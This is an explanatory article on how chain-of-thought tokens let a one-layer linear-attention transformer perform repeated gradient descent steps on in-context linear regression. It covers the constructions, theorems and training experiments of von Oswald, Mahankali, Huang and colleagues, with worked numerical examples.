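# Chain of thought as extra optimization steps: how generated tokens let a fixed-depth transformer keep iterating

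## What is an optimization step inside a transformer, and how many fit in one forward pass?

Chain of thought (CoT) is text that a language model generates before its final answer and reads back as input. Models often solve arithmetic and multi-step problems better with it, and one explanation is that the text provides extra steps of an iterative calculation. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing output. If it outputs an intermediate estimate and reads it back as input, the same layers can improve the estimate further. Researchers have worked out this idea in most detail for linear regression solved by gradient descent, a problem simple enough that they can write every step in closed form. Most of their results come from small models trained only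 on this task.

### Tokens, layers and forward passes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) therefore writes the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it.

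A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change to every vector and adds it to the old value, an addition called the residual connection. An iterative method similarly produces each new estimate by adding a correction to the old one. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, which processes each token on its own.

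An attention layer computes a weighted sum for each token. It first multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the other token receives. The softmax function then makes all the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. The layer multiplies each value by its token's weight and adds up the results. Most layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

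A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one new token. The layers run in order because each takes the output of the one below it as input. A longer prompt gives every layer more tokens to process in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. It first drew wide attention with OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which could pick up a translation or arithmetic task from a few worked examples. Since the weights stay fixed, any learning must happen in the forward pass. Ott describes two main accounts of it. In one, the model infers which of the tasks from its training it has been given, a form of Bayesian inference. In the other, the layers carry out something like gradient descent on the examples. The work on chain of thought as extra optimization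 steps grew out of this second account.

### Gradient descent on least squares

The standard test problem is linear regression. A prompt contains n examples, each with an input x_i, which is a vector of d numbers, and an output y_i = w*·x_i. The hidden vector w* belongs to the task and changes from prompt to prompt. Least squares looks for the vector w that minimises the average squared error

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)².

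Gradient descent starts from a guess, usually w_0 = 0, and repeats the update

w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/n) X(Xᵀw_t − y).

Here X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs, y is the column of outputs, and the iterate w_t is the estimate after t steps. The bracket holds the current prediction error on each example. Multiplying these errors by X and dividing by n gives the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The update moves w_t in the opposite direction, and the step size η sets how far it moves.

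How quickly this works depends on the shape of the data. Substituting y = Xᵀw* into the update gives

w_{t+1} − w* = (I − ηS)(w_t − w*), with S = XXᵀ/n.

If the inputs are centred on zero, the matrix S is their covariance. S has d perpendicular eigenvectors and multiplies each one by a number λ, its eigenvalue, which equals the mean squared size of the inputs along that direction. The error therefore splits into d separate components, one along each eigenvector, and one step multiplies each component by its own factor (1 − ηλ). After t steps, each component has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^t.

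One step size has to serve all directions at once. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an online article on optimization methods, derives the consequences. The iterates converge only if ηλ lies between 0 and 2 in every direction, so the largest eigenvalue caps the step size, while the components with small eigenvalues barely move. The best fixed compromise is η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max). With it, the slowest components shrink per step by

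(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = λ_max/λ_min.

The ratio κ is the condition number. If κ is 1, the inputs vary equally in all directions and a single step reaches the answer. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, κ is 100 and the best step size is about 1.98. Each step then multiplies the error along the flat direction by 1 − 0.0198, or about 0.98. It multiplies the error along the steep direction by about −0.98, so every step overshoots the solution and lands almost as far away on the other side.

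### One attention layer as one gradient step

The claim that a transformer layer can perform such a step comes largely from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023). They removed the softmax from attention, leaving linear self-attention, whose output has a closed form. They put each example in a single token (x_i, y_i) and added a query token that holds a test input x_test and a zero where its output should go.

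Starting from w_0 = 0, one gradient step gives w_1 = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for the test input is then

w_1·x_test = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i·x_test).

The right-hand side is already linear attention, with the test input as the query, the inputs x_i as keys and the outputs y_i as values. The constant η/n goes into the matrix that scales the layer's output.

In a one-dimensional case with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), w* = 2. For a test input of 3, the dot products are 3 and 6, and the weighted sum of outputs is 2·3 + 4·6 = 30. With η = 0.2, multiplying by η/n = 0.1 gives a prediction of 3. One step of gradient descent gives w_1 = 1 and therefore the same prediction. The correct value is 6, so the step halves the error, which matches the factor 1 − 0.2·2.5 = 0.5.

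The next layer needs a record of the progress so far to continue. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the first layer stores this record in the data without writing out w_1. It replaces every output y_i with the part that the new estimate fails to explain, y_i − w_1·x_i. In the example, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second identical layer performs a gradient step on these remainders, which adds 1.5 to the prediction and brings it to 4.5, the same value a second step of gradient descent would give. A stack of K layers can thus perform K steps.

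So far this shows only what a transformer can represent. To see what training finds, the same team trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated tasks, each with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs, and never repeated a task. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, whose step size they tuned over 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. The trained weights also matched the hand-built ones. When the researchers corrected for an arbitrary scale factor and averaged the two sets of weights, the resulting layer performed just as well. On inputs drawn from a wider range than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together. This is good evidence that the layer had learned the update rule itself, because there would be no reason for a layer that had only fitted the training range to fail in the same way.

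They also applied the one trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for only a single application. The loss soon diverged, as it did for gradient descent with a step size tuned for one step. The factor (1 − ηλ) explains the divergence. A step size that is best on average for one step can exceed 2/λ in the steepest direction of some prompts, and the error in that direction then grows with every repetition. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods lowered the loss steadily over 50 steps. A model that generates a chain of thought reuses its weights in a similar way. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses this arrangement mathematically, using a linear attention layer that learns an update rule in training and then applies it repeatedly to a new task.

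### Why one layer stops at one step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that a single linear attention layer can do no better on this problem than one step of gradient descent, assuming Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions and allowing noise in the outputs. Any weights that minimise the expected error then make the layer compute one step from zero, with a particular step size.

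The proof begins by rewriting the loss as, up to a constant, the average squared distance between the layer's linear predictor and the ridge regression solution. Ridge regression is a form of least squares that penalises large weights, and its solution is the best possible predictor here. Computing it requires the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs. One linear attention layer only multiplies and adds, and its predictor can depend on the inputs at most quadratically, so it cannot reproduce that inverse. The closest it can come on average is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, which is the first gradient step.

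The step that the best layer performs depends more on the spread of the inputs than on the form of the outputs. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer performs a preconditioned step, using a fixed matrix to compensate for the uneven spread. It still performs one step of linear regression when the outputs come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network.

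A theorem about the best weights doesn't establish that training reaches them. Mahankali and colleagues credit concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues with showing that an idealised, continuous form of gradient training brings a one-layer linear transformer to the optimum.

The same limit applies when the model has to output the vector w* itself, a task known as in-context weight prediction. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved that one linear attention layer without chain of thought again does best with a single step, of size n/(n + d + 1). That step size implies that a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the squared error remains on average. With d = 10 dimensions and n = 20 examples, this is 11/31, or about 35%, even though 20 noiseless examples determine w* exactly. In their model, generating tokens allows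 the transformer to take more steps.

Actual language models keep the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step, while two heads came much closer. For small arguments, the exponential inside softmax is roughly 1 + z. Gradient descent needs the z term, but the constant 1 adds an offset that a second head can subtract. In the one-layer models that He, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, training from random weights sorted the heads into a positive and a negative group, which together approximate one gradient step with a correction for bias. With only one head, the model instead learned a kernel regressor, which predicts by averaging the outputs of examples that resemble the query. Softmax attention also handled prompts longer than those in training, whereas linear attention needs an explicit adjustment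 for length.

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a classification problem instead of least squares, and *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies an iterative method that is faster than plain gradient descent.

### How far 32 layers get

Suppose a model has 32 layers, each layer performs one gradient step, and the data has a condition number of 100. This means the inputs spread ten times as widely in one direction as in another, which is not extreme. With the best fixed step size, the slowest error component shrinks by a factor of 99/101, or about 0.98, per step. After 32 steps, about 53% of it remains. Reducing it a thousandfold takes about 346 steps, or 11 forward passes if each pass can start from the previous pass's estimate.

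The answer depends heavily on the condition number:

| Condition number κ | Factor per step | Error left after 32 steps | Steps for a thousandfold reduction | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.16% | 35 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 53% | 346 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 94% | 3,454 | 108 |

For large κ, the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to κ, so extra layers help only modestly. At κ = 100, doubling the depth to 64 layers would still leave about 28% of the slowest component.

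One step per layer is an assumption, and there is evidence that a layer can achieve more or less than that. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, trained stacks of K linear attention layers generally beat K steps of plain gradient descent, because the layers also learned to transform the inputs in a way that lowers the condition number κ. The preconditioned step that Mahankali and colleagues derived has a similar effect. If the inputs have the same uneven spread in every prompt, training can build the correction into the weights, and the relevant κ then reflects only the unevenness that remains.

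Other results suggest that a transformer takes fewer steps than it has layers. The one-layer construction relies on tokens that already pair each input with its output, which ordinary text does not provide. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer model the inputs and outputs as separate tokens, it matched only one gradient step, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each output next to its input. A construction by Akyürek and colleagues uses several layers for a single step. The layers of a language model also have many other things to compute, which Mahankali and colleagues note may limit the capacity available for any one problem. All the measurements here come from small transformers trained on regression, so the figure of 11 passes illustrates the shortage of depth but does not estimate how many steps a deployed model takes.

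## How does a generated token add one more gradient step?

A one-layer model can perform only one gradient step per forward pass, so to take a second step it must carry its estimate over to the next pass. Huang and colleagues do this by having the model write the estimate as a token. They specify the prompt format and every entry of the layer's weight matrices, and the resulting model performs one more exact step of gradient descent on each forward pass.

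### The prompt

The task is in-context weight prediction, in which the model outputs the vector w* itself. The inputs and w* are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions.

The input to the model is a matrix Z_0 whose columns are the tokens. The first n tokens each hold one example. The last token holds the starting estimate w_0, which is the zero vector. Every token has the same four blocks:

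| Block | Entries | Example token | Estimate token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | d | x_i | 0 |
| Output | 1 | y_i | 0 |
| Weight slot | d | 0 | w_0 |
| Marker | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A token therefore has 2d + 2 entries. Because examples and estimates occupy different rows, the layer can multiply them by different numbers. Huang and colleagues took this separation and the constant in the last row from a construction by Bai and colleagues, in which several stacked layers perform explicit gradient steps on a weight vector.

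The marker distinguishes the two kinds of token, as *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* explains for the same prompt format. It also lets the calculation start, because the first estimate is zero. Without the marker, the last token would be all zeros, so every score computed from it would be zero and the estimate would never change.

### The two weight matrices

The model is one layer of linear self-attention with a residual connection. To simplify the algebra, Huang and colleagues merge the query and key matrices into a single matrix W. They also merge the value matrix with the matrix that scales the layer's output, and call the result V. If z is the last token in the sequence, the layer's output at that position is

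f(z) = z + (1/n) Σ_j (z_jᵀWz) Vz_j,

where the sum runs over all tokens z_j in the sequence. The number z_jᵀWz is the score of token j, and the vector Vz_j is what that token contributes. The term z in front is the residual connection.

Almost all entries of the two matrices are zero. The table gives them block by block, with the four columns of each matrix in the order input, output, weight slot, marker:

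| Row block | V* | W* |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, I, 0 |
| Output | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Weight slot | −ηI, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Marker | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

I is the d-by-d identity matrix and η is the step size. For d = 10, the two matrices have 968 entries in total, and only 21 are nonzero. Huang and colleagues choose these values by hand at this stage, which doesn't explain how training arrives at them.

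Suppose the last token holds the current estimate w, so that z = (0, 0, w, 1). Multiplying it by W* moves w into the input block and turns the marker into a −1 in the output block:

W*z = (w, −1, 0, 0).

The score of an example token (x_i, y_i, 0, 0) is its dot product with this vector, which is x_i·w − y_i. This is the current prediction error on that example, the first quantity needed to compute the gradient.

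Earlier estimates remain in the sequence but do not affect the next gradient step. An estimate token (0, 0, w_j, 1) has zeros in its first two blocks, and W*z has zeros in its last two, so their dot product is zero. V* also maps these tokens to zero, because its only nonzero block multiplies the input rows, which are zero in estimate tokens.

For an example token, V* copies the input x_i into the weight slot and multiplies it by −η. Adding up the contributions and dividing by n gives

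−(η/n) Σ_i (x_i·w − y_i) x_i,

which is exactly the change that gradient descent makes to w. The residual connection adds this change to the old token, and the output is

(0, 0, w − (η/n)X(Xᵀw − y), 1).

In von Oswald and colleagues' stacked-layer construction, the query was a test input and each layer changed the outputs y_i. Here the query is the estimate, the scores are the errors, and the examples don't change.

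### Why the same weights can repeat the step

The output token is a valid estimate token because it has zeros in the first two blocks, a new estimate in the weight slot and a 1 in the marker row. The model appends it to the sequence and runs again. The new token is now last, so the next pass computes a gradient step from the new estimate. By induction, each further pass performs one more step with the same transformer weights.

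If the model generates k intermediate tokens, it performs k + 1 updates. The tokens hold w_1 to w_k, and a final pass reads w_k and outputs w_{k+1} as the answer. With k = 0 there is no chain of thought, and the single pass performs a single update. (Huang and colleagues number the answer w_k in the short statement of their theorem and w_{k+1} in the formal one. The second matches the calculation.)

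The layer divides by n, the number of examples, even though the sequence grows by one token per pass. If it divided by the full length instead, each generated token would slightly reduce the step size. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* achieves the same effect by scaling the inputs and outputs by 1/√n instead of dividing in the attention formula. That paper also gives every estimate token a position label, which fixes the maximum number of steps in advance. Huang and colleagues don't label their tokens this way, so their model repeats the same step for as long as it generates.

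Only the newest estimate affects the next one. The older estimate tokens contribute zero, so deleting them all would not change the output. The examples have to stay in the sequence, though, because every pass recomputes the gradient from all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two examples in two dimensions, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 2), and w* = (1, 1), so the outputs are y_1 = 1 and y_2 = 2. The example tokens are (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), and the starting estimate's token is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The step size is 0.4.

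In the first pass, multiplying the last token by W* gives (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0). The two examples get the scores −1 and −2, which are the errors of a model that predicts zero for everything. Their contributions through V* are (−0.4, 0) and (0, −0.8). The weighted sum is (0.4, 1.6), and dividing by n = 2 gives a change of (0.2, 0.8). Repeating this with each new estimate gives:

| Forward pass | Estimate read | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 | Change | Estimate written |
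|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | −1 | −2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.4 | (0.16, 0.16) | (0.36, 0.96) |
| 3 | (0.36, 0.96) | −0.64 | −0.08 | (0.128, 0.032) | (0.488, 0.992) |

In this example, S = XXᵀ/n has eigenvalues 0.5 and 2, so each step multiplies the error in the first coordinate by 1 − 0.4·0.5 = 0.8 and the error in the second by 1 − 0.4·2 = 0.2. After 3 steps, the second coordinate is within 0.01 of the answer, but the first is not yet halfway there. The first needs 21 steps to get that close, because 0.8^20 is still slightly above 0.01. A one-layer model would therefore have to generate 20 intermediate tokens and then the answer.

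A larger step size speeds up the slow coordinate, but too large a step makes the other coordinate diverge. The best fixed value is 2/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8, which multiplies one error by 0.6 and the other by −0.6 at each step and brings both within 0.01 after 10 steps. At η = 1 the second factor is −1, so the second coordinate alternates between 2 and 0 indefinitely. Above 1 it diverges. With η = 1.5 the factor is −2, and successive passes give 3, −3, 9 and −15 in the second coordinate, while the first coordinate converges quickly and reaches 0.98 by the third pass. The weights in these cases differ only in the value of η inside V*. Whether extra tokens improve the answer or make it worse therefore depends on how η compares with the data in the prompt.

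### The best that one pass can do

To measure how much the extra tokens help, Huang and colleagues compare models that generate them with the best possible model that generates none. They define the loss as half the squared distance between the output and w*, averaged over prompts. Their Theorem 3.1 formalizes the one-step limit by showing that the best model without extra tokens performs a single gradient step from zero, with step size η* = n/(n + d + 1). The theorem covers every choice of V and W, including matrices with no zero entries. They prove it by replacing w* in the loss with the one-step solution (η*/n)Xy and showing that this changes the loss only by a constant that doesn't depend on the weights.

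The formula for the first pass gives a more direct explanation. Write V_31 for the block of V in its third row and first column, and so on. Since w_0 = 0, the weight slot of the output contains

(1/n)(V_31 + V_32 w*ᵀ) XXᵀ (W_14 + w_24 w*) + (1/n)V_34 w_44.

The vectors w* and −w* are equally likely, so any term that stays the same when w* changes sign cannot help predict it and only adds error on average. The terms that do change sign reduce to a fixed matrix times Xy, since Xy = XXᵀw*. Whatever its weights, the layer can therefore do no better than multiply Xy by a fixed matrix. Because the inputs have no preferred direction, the best such matrix is a multiple of the identity.

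The block W_13, which holds the identity matrix in the construction, does not appear in this formula because in the first pass it multiplies w_0, which is zero. It affects the result only once the model reads back a nonzero estimate.

The value of η* follows from a short calculation. After one step of size η the remaining error is (I − ηS)w*. Averaging its squared length over prompts gives the expected loss

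L(η) = (d/2)(1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n).

With infinitely many examples S would equal the identity, and a step of size 1 would land exactly on w*. With finitely many, S varies from prompt to prompt, and its average square is larger than the identity by the factor (n + d + 1)/n. A full step then overshoots in some directions, so a smaller one does better on average. Minimising L(η) gives η* and the loss

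L(η*) = d(d + 1)/(2(n + d + 1)).

For d = 10 and n = 20, the sizes Huang and colleagues use in their experiments, the best step size is 20/31, or about 0.65, and the loss is 55/31, or about 1.77. Always answering with the zero vector gives a loss of 5, and a step of size 1 gives 2.75.

More generally, Corollary 3.1 shows that without chain of thought, the loss is at least of order d²/n. If n grows only a little faster than d, the loss goes to infinity as d increases. However, the loss sums the errors of d coordinates, so the loss of the zero vector, d/2, also grows with d. Relative to that baseline, the error slowly falls to zero if n grows faster than d.

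In ten dimensions, ten noiseless examples almost always determine w* exactly, but the best one-pass model would need 1,089 to bring its loss down to 1% of the baseline. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical work mostly kept the dimension d fixed and let the number of examples n go to infinity. In that limit, one step is enough.

### What the generated tokens add

A single generated token is enough to beat the best one-pass model. With d = 10, n = 20 and a step size of 0.4, the expected loss is 2.24 after one update and 1.45 after two, where the second figure comes from the same kind of calculation with higher powers of S. The lowest expected loss that any choice of weights can reach in one pass is 1.77.

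By Theorem 3.2, the error remaining after k generated tokens is (I − ηS)^(k+1) w*. In the formal version, Huang and colleagues assume that the number of examples is of order d·log⁵d, that η is between 0.1 and 0.9, and that k is at least a constant times log d. The expected loss is then at most 1/poly(d), so it shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/d.

So few steps are enough because n is much larger than d. The matrix S is then close to the identity, and each step multiplies the error in every direction by roughly 1 − η. The loss after k tokens is about

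(d/2)(1 − η)^(2(k+1)).

The factor d in front grows with the dimension, but the power of (1 − η) falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a number of steps proportional to log d more than offsets that growth. If S were exactly the identity and η were 0.4, reaching a loss below 1/d would take 4 updates in 10 dimensions, 13 in 1,000 dimensions and 22 in 100,000. With a constant step size, the model also needs at least order log d steps, because each step removes only a constant share of the error.

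This logarithm depends on well-conditioned data. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* lets n grow only in proportion to d, so the eigenvalues of S stay spread out however large the problem becomes. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, gives their range as about 0.09 to 2.9 for n = 2d and large d, which is a condition number of about 34. With η = 0.4, reducing the slowest component a thousandfold then takes 198 updates, compared with 14 if S is the identity.

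The construction works for any data on which gradient descent converges, but the number of tokens it needs grows with the condition number, as the number of layers does in a deep model. The theorem therefore proves a gap between one layer with chain of thought and one layer without it. It does not show that a short chain is enough for badly conditioned problems, where a model runs out of layers soonest.

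### What the construction assumes

The tokens are vectors of real numbers, so the model passes on its estimate at full precision and never chooses a word from a vocabulary. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* uses the same arrangement, and so describes its tokens as parameter estimates rather than steps in natural language. Losing precision can matter even in two dimensions. If the model in the worked example rounded every estimate to one decimal place, its first coordinate would stall at 0.8. Writing a whole vector in discrete tokens has further drawbacks, which depend on how much precision the method needs.

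The format also reserves d entries in each token for the weight estimate, in addition to the d entries for an input, so a model built for ten dimensions cannot handle an eleventh. As in the stacked-layer construction, each example is given as a complete pair in a single token. The marker is provided too, whereas a language model reading ordinary text would have to work out which numbers are its latest estimate.

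The outputs contain no noise, but the layer could perform gradient steps even if they did, because it takes each y_i from the prompt and never uses the equation y_i = w*·x_i. With noise, though, the steps would no longer lead to w*, because gradient descent approaches the least squares solution, which equals w* only if the outputs are exact. Suppose y_1 in the worked example were 1.1 instead of 1. The first coordinate would pass the correct value of 1 at the eleventh step and then move away from it towards 1.1, so the guarantee in Theorem 3.2 that the distance to w* keeps shrinking would fail. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) studies the same task with Gaussian noise added to the outputs.

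Huang and colleagues list the lack of softmax as a limitation. The construction needs negative scores, because a prediction can be too low as well as too high, and it needs a score of zero to mean that a token has no influence. Softmax makes every weight positive and gives substantial weight to a token with a score of zero. In the second pass of the worked example, the scores are −0.8 and −0.4 for the examples and 0 for both estimate tokens. Softmax would convert them into weights of about 14%, 21%, 32% and 32%, so the two estimate tokens, which should have no influence, would take almost two thirds of the total. The estimate would also move away from w*, because V* multiplies the inputs by −η on the assumption that the errors keep their signs, and softmax would make them all positive.

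These weights therefore fail with softmax, but others may work, since two softmax heads together can approximate a gradient step. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* reports that softmax models trained on weight prediction behave qualitatively like its linear model. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* also keeps the softmax and studies a classification version of the task in transformers with several layers.

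## Can training find this procedure?

Huang and colleagues chose their model's weights by hand. This proves that one layer can represent multi-step gradient descent, but training might find weights that fit the training prompts in a different way. They also studied training, through theorems and experiments, and found that a model can learn the hand-built procedure from examples of correct gradient descent iterates. It is harder to establish whether a model also learns the procedure when training supplies only the correct final answer.

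### The training objective

For every random prompt, Huang and colleagues run ordinary gradient descent with the same step size η and record its iterates w_1 to w_k as a teacher trajectory. During training, the model reads the examples and the correct iterates up to w_i, and its target output is the next iterate, w_{i+1}. It never reads its own outputs during training, so a bad estimate at one step cannot spoil the input to the next. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Language models learn to predict text the same way, from the correct preceding words.

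The loss for one prompt adds up the squared errors of all the steps:

½ Σ_{i=0}^{k} ‖f(Z_i) − (0, 0, w_{i+1}, 1)‖².

Here Z_i is the prompt with the correct iterates up to w_i, and f(Z_i) is the model's output. The last target, w_{k+1}, is the true vector w* instead of another iterate. Gradient descent does not quite reach w* in k + 1 steps, so even the hand-built model has a small positive loss.

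Teacher forcing turns one long calculation into k + 1 one-step problems, each with its own target. However, a low training loss does not guarantee a good answer at test time, because the model must then continue from its own imperfect estimates. Huang and colleagues therefore measure performance separately by letting the model generate all k tokens itself and comparing its final output with w*.

### Training from a favourable start

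Theorem 4.1 states that gradient flow, a version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings the training loss below any chosen ε, down to a limit of 1/poly(d), in a time of order log d + log(1/ε). Gradient flow changes the model's matrices V and W during training. The gradient descent that the model itself performs changes only the estimate w.

The conditions on n, η and k are much the same as in Theorem 3.2, so n must again exceed d by logarithmic factors. The loss is an average over all possible prompts, which amounts to unlimited training data. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* drops this assumption and studies training on a finite number of noisy tasks.

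The starting weights must also be zero except in three blocks, the same three as in the hand-built model. V_31 writes the inputs into the weight slot, W_13 reads the current estimate, and w_24 reads the outputs. V_31 and W_13 must start as symmetric matrices with the same eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of V_31 must start below zero and those of W_13 between zero and ½, all at least some fixed distance from zero.

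Huang and colleagues keep w_24 fixed at −1. Otherwise, doubling W_13 and w_24 while halving V_31 would give the same model, so infinitely many solutions would be equally good. The blocks that start at zero also stay there, because their gradients for w* and −w* cancel on average. The theorem therefore shows that training finds the right values for the relevant blocks, but not how training would discover which blocks are relevant.

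### The two stages of the proof

Because V_31 and W_13 share their eigenvectors, the proof can follow each direction separately. Each direction has one eigenvalue v of V_31, with target −η, and one eigenvalue u of W_13, with target 1. If n were infinite, S would equal the identity and the directions would not affect each other at all. Solving the resulting equations numerically for k = 20 and η = 0.4, from a start of v = −1 and u = 0.5, gives:

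| Training time | v (target −0.4) | u (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 1.01 |
| 1 | −0.49 | 1.01 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

The eigenvalue u settles first because in most steps of a teacher trajectory, the estimate is already close to w* and the correct change is almost zero. A model with u = 0.5 computes its prediction errors from half the estimate, so it would keep making large changes even at the right answer. Each step near w* therefore adds to the loss, and a longer trajectory pushes u towards 1 more strongly. The eigenvalue v sets the step size. Once u is right, the model learns v mainly from the first few steps, which are the only ones with sizeable changes to imitate.

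With a finite number of examples, the directions interact, but Huang and colleagues prove that this interaction is at most of order 1/log² d during the first stage, so each direction still moves almost independently. At the end of the stage, every eigenvalue is close to its target, with an error that shrinks as a power of 1/log d.

That accuracy isn't enough in high dimensions, because the errors in all d directions add up. A squared error of 0.01 in each of 1,000 directions gives a total of 10. The second stage of the proof shows that the interaction terms near the target are proportional to the remaining errors, with small coefficients, so they shrink as the errors shrink and never outweigh the pull towards the target. All directions then converge together, and the total error falls exponentially with training time.

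### From correct iterates to the model's own outputs

Theorem 4.2 covers the trained model in use, when it reads its own estimates. It also allows the inputs to have a different covariance from the one in training, which was the identity. All eigenvalues λ of the new covariance must satisfy

δ/η ≤ λ ≤ (2 − δ)/η

for some constant δ > 0. This is the convergence condition 0 < ηλ < 2 with a safety margin of δ at both ends. With η = 0.4 and δ = 0.2, the eigenvalues may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 4.5. For such inputs, a number of steps proportional to log d again brings the error down to 1/poly(d).

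The margin also explains why errors do not compound. The learned weights are slightly off, so each forward pass adds a small error, say of size e. Every later pass multiplies that error by at most about 1 − δ, just as it shrinks the distance to w*. The total is then at most

e(1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …) = e/δ,

or five times e for δ = 0.2, however many tokens the model generates. Without the margin, the same repetition could amplify the errors.

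The model may also take more steps at inference than the teacher trajectories contained. How much this helps depends on which weights have errors. An error in V_31 changes only the speed of convergence, but an error in W_13 changes the end point, because the update stops changing the estimate only when W_13 w = w*. If training left W_13 at 1.01 times the identity, the estimates would converge to a vector about 1% too short, and more steps would not correct this.

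### Training from a random start

Huang and colleagues trained the full one-layer model from random initial weights, with d = 10, n = 20 and η = 0.4. They used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for 750 iterations of 1,000 prompts each. Each experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor.

With k = 20, the trained matrices had the same pattern as the hand-built ones. Only the 21 entries that the construction uses were clearly nonzero. Since w_24 was free to change, the blocks took the form W_13 = αI, w_24 = −α and V_31 = −(η/α)I for some number α, whose sign varied with the random start. The factor α cancels when the layer multiplies the blocks, so the model performs the same gradient step for any α.

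Here, training found the relevant blocks without help and with few examples. The theorem's condition on n would require about 650 examples for d = 10 if its unstated constant were 1. At least at this small scale, training seems to work under less favourable conditions than the proof requires.

The researchers then trained models with k = 10, 20, 30 and 40. In every case the final loss was close to zero, compared with 1.77 for the best model without generated tokens. The loss also kept falling as k increased, since directions with small eigenvalues converge slowly. For an eigenvalue of 0.1, 11 updates leave 64% of the error and 41 updates leave 19%. The loss behaved the same way on ten input covariances that were not used in training but satisfied the condition of Theorem 4.2.

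*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* also finds that a model trained only on gradient descent iterates learns multi-step gradient descent. Further training on the true weight vectors then leads the model away from its teacher's method. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) uses the same kind of stepwise loss for a model with three attention heads, which square or cube their scores. Gradient flow again reaches the hand-built weights from a suitable starting point.

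### Does the model only copy its teacher?

These results are arguably unsurprising, because the training data consist of gradient descent iterates, the model can reproduce them almost exactly, and the loss is lowest when it does. The hard part of reasoning may be finding which intermediate results are useful, and here the teacher trajectory supplies them. Much of the training of reasoning models instead rewards a correct final answer without specifying the steps before it.

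Some earlier evidence suggests that a model can learn an update step without being shown one to imitate. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer only to predict correctly, and it still learned a gradient step. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* trains its one-layer model to match the true weight vector, without intermediate targets. Its analysis fixes most parameter blocks in advance, but in experiments that trained all of them, those blocks ended close to the assumed values or stayed negligible. However, both results concern learning a single update, not a long sequence whose intermediate steps are unconstrained.

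Huang and colleagues also study a looped transformer, which applies the same layer L times to its hidden states before producing output. The loss depends only on the final prediction for a test input, so the intermediate steps are not supervised. They prove that gradient flow can reduce this loss to any polynomially small value if L is proportional to log d and there are enough examples. But they train only one matrix and set the rest of the layer by hand, so much of the gradient step is built in before training starts.

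Their bound on training time is also much larger than the bound with teacher forcing. It grows almost in proportion to d/ε when L is large, while the teacher-forcing bound in Theorem 4.1 grows only with the logarithms of d and 1/ε. After L loops, a weight error of 0.1 contributes roughly 0.1^(2L) to the final loss, so the loss is almost flat near the solution and its gradients are very small. The two bounds apply to different models, so they don't directly measure the benefit of teacher forcing, but they suggest that it can be large.

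### A theorem without intermediate targets

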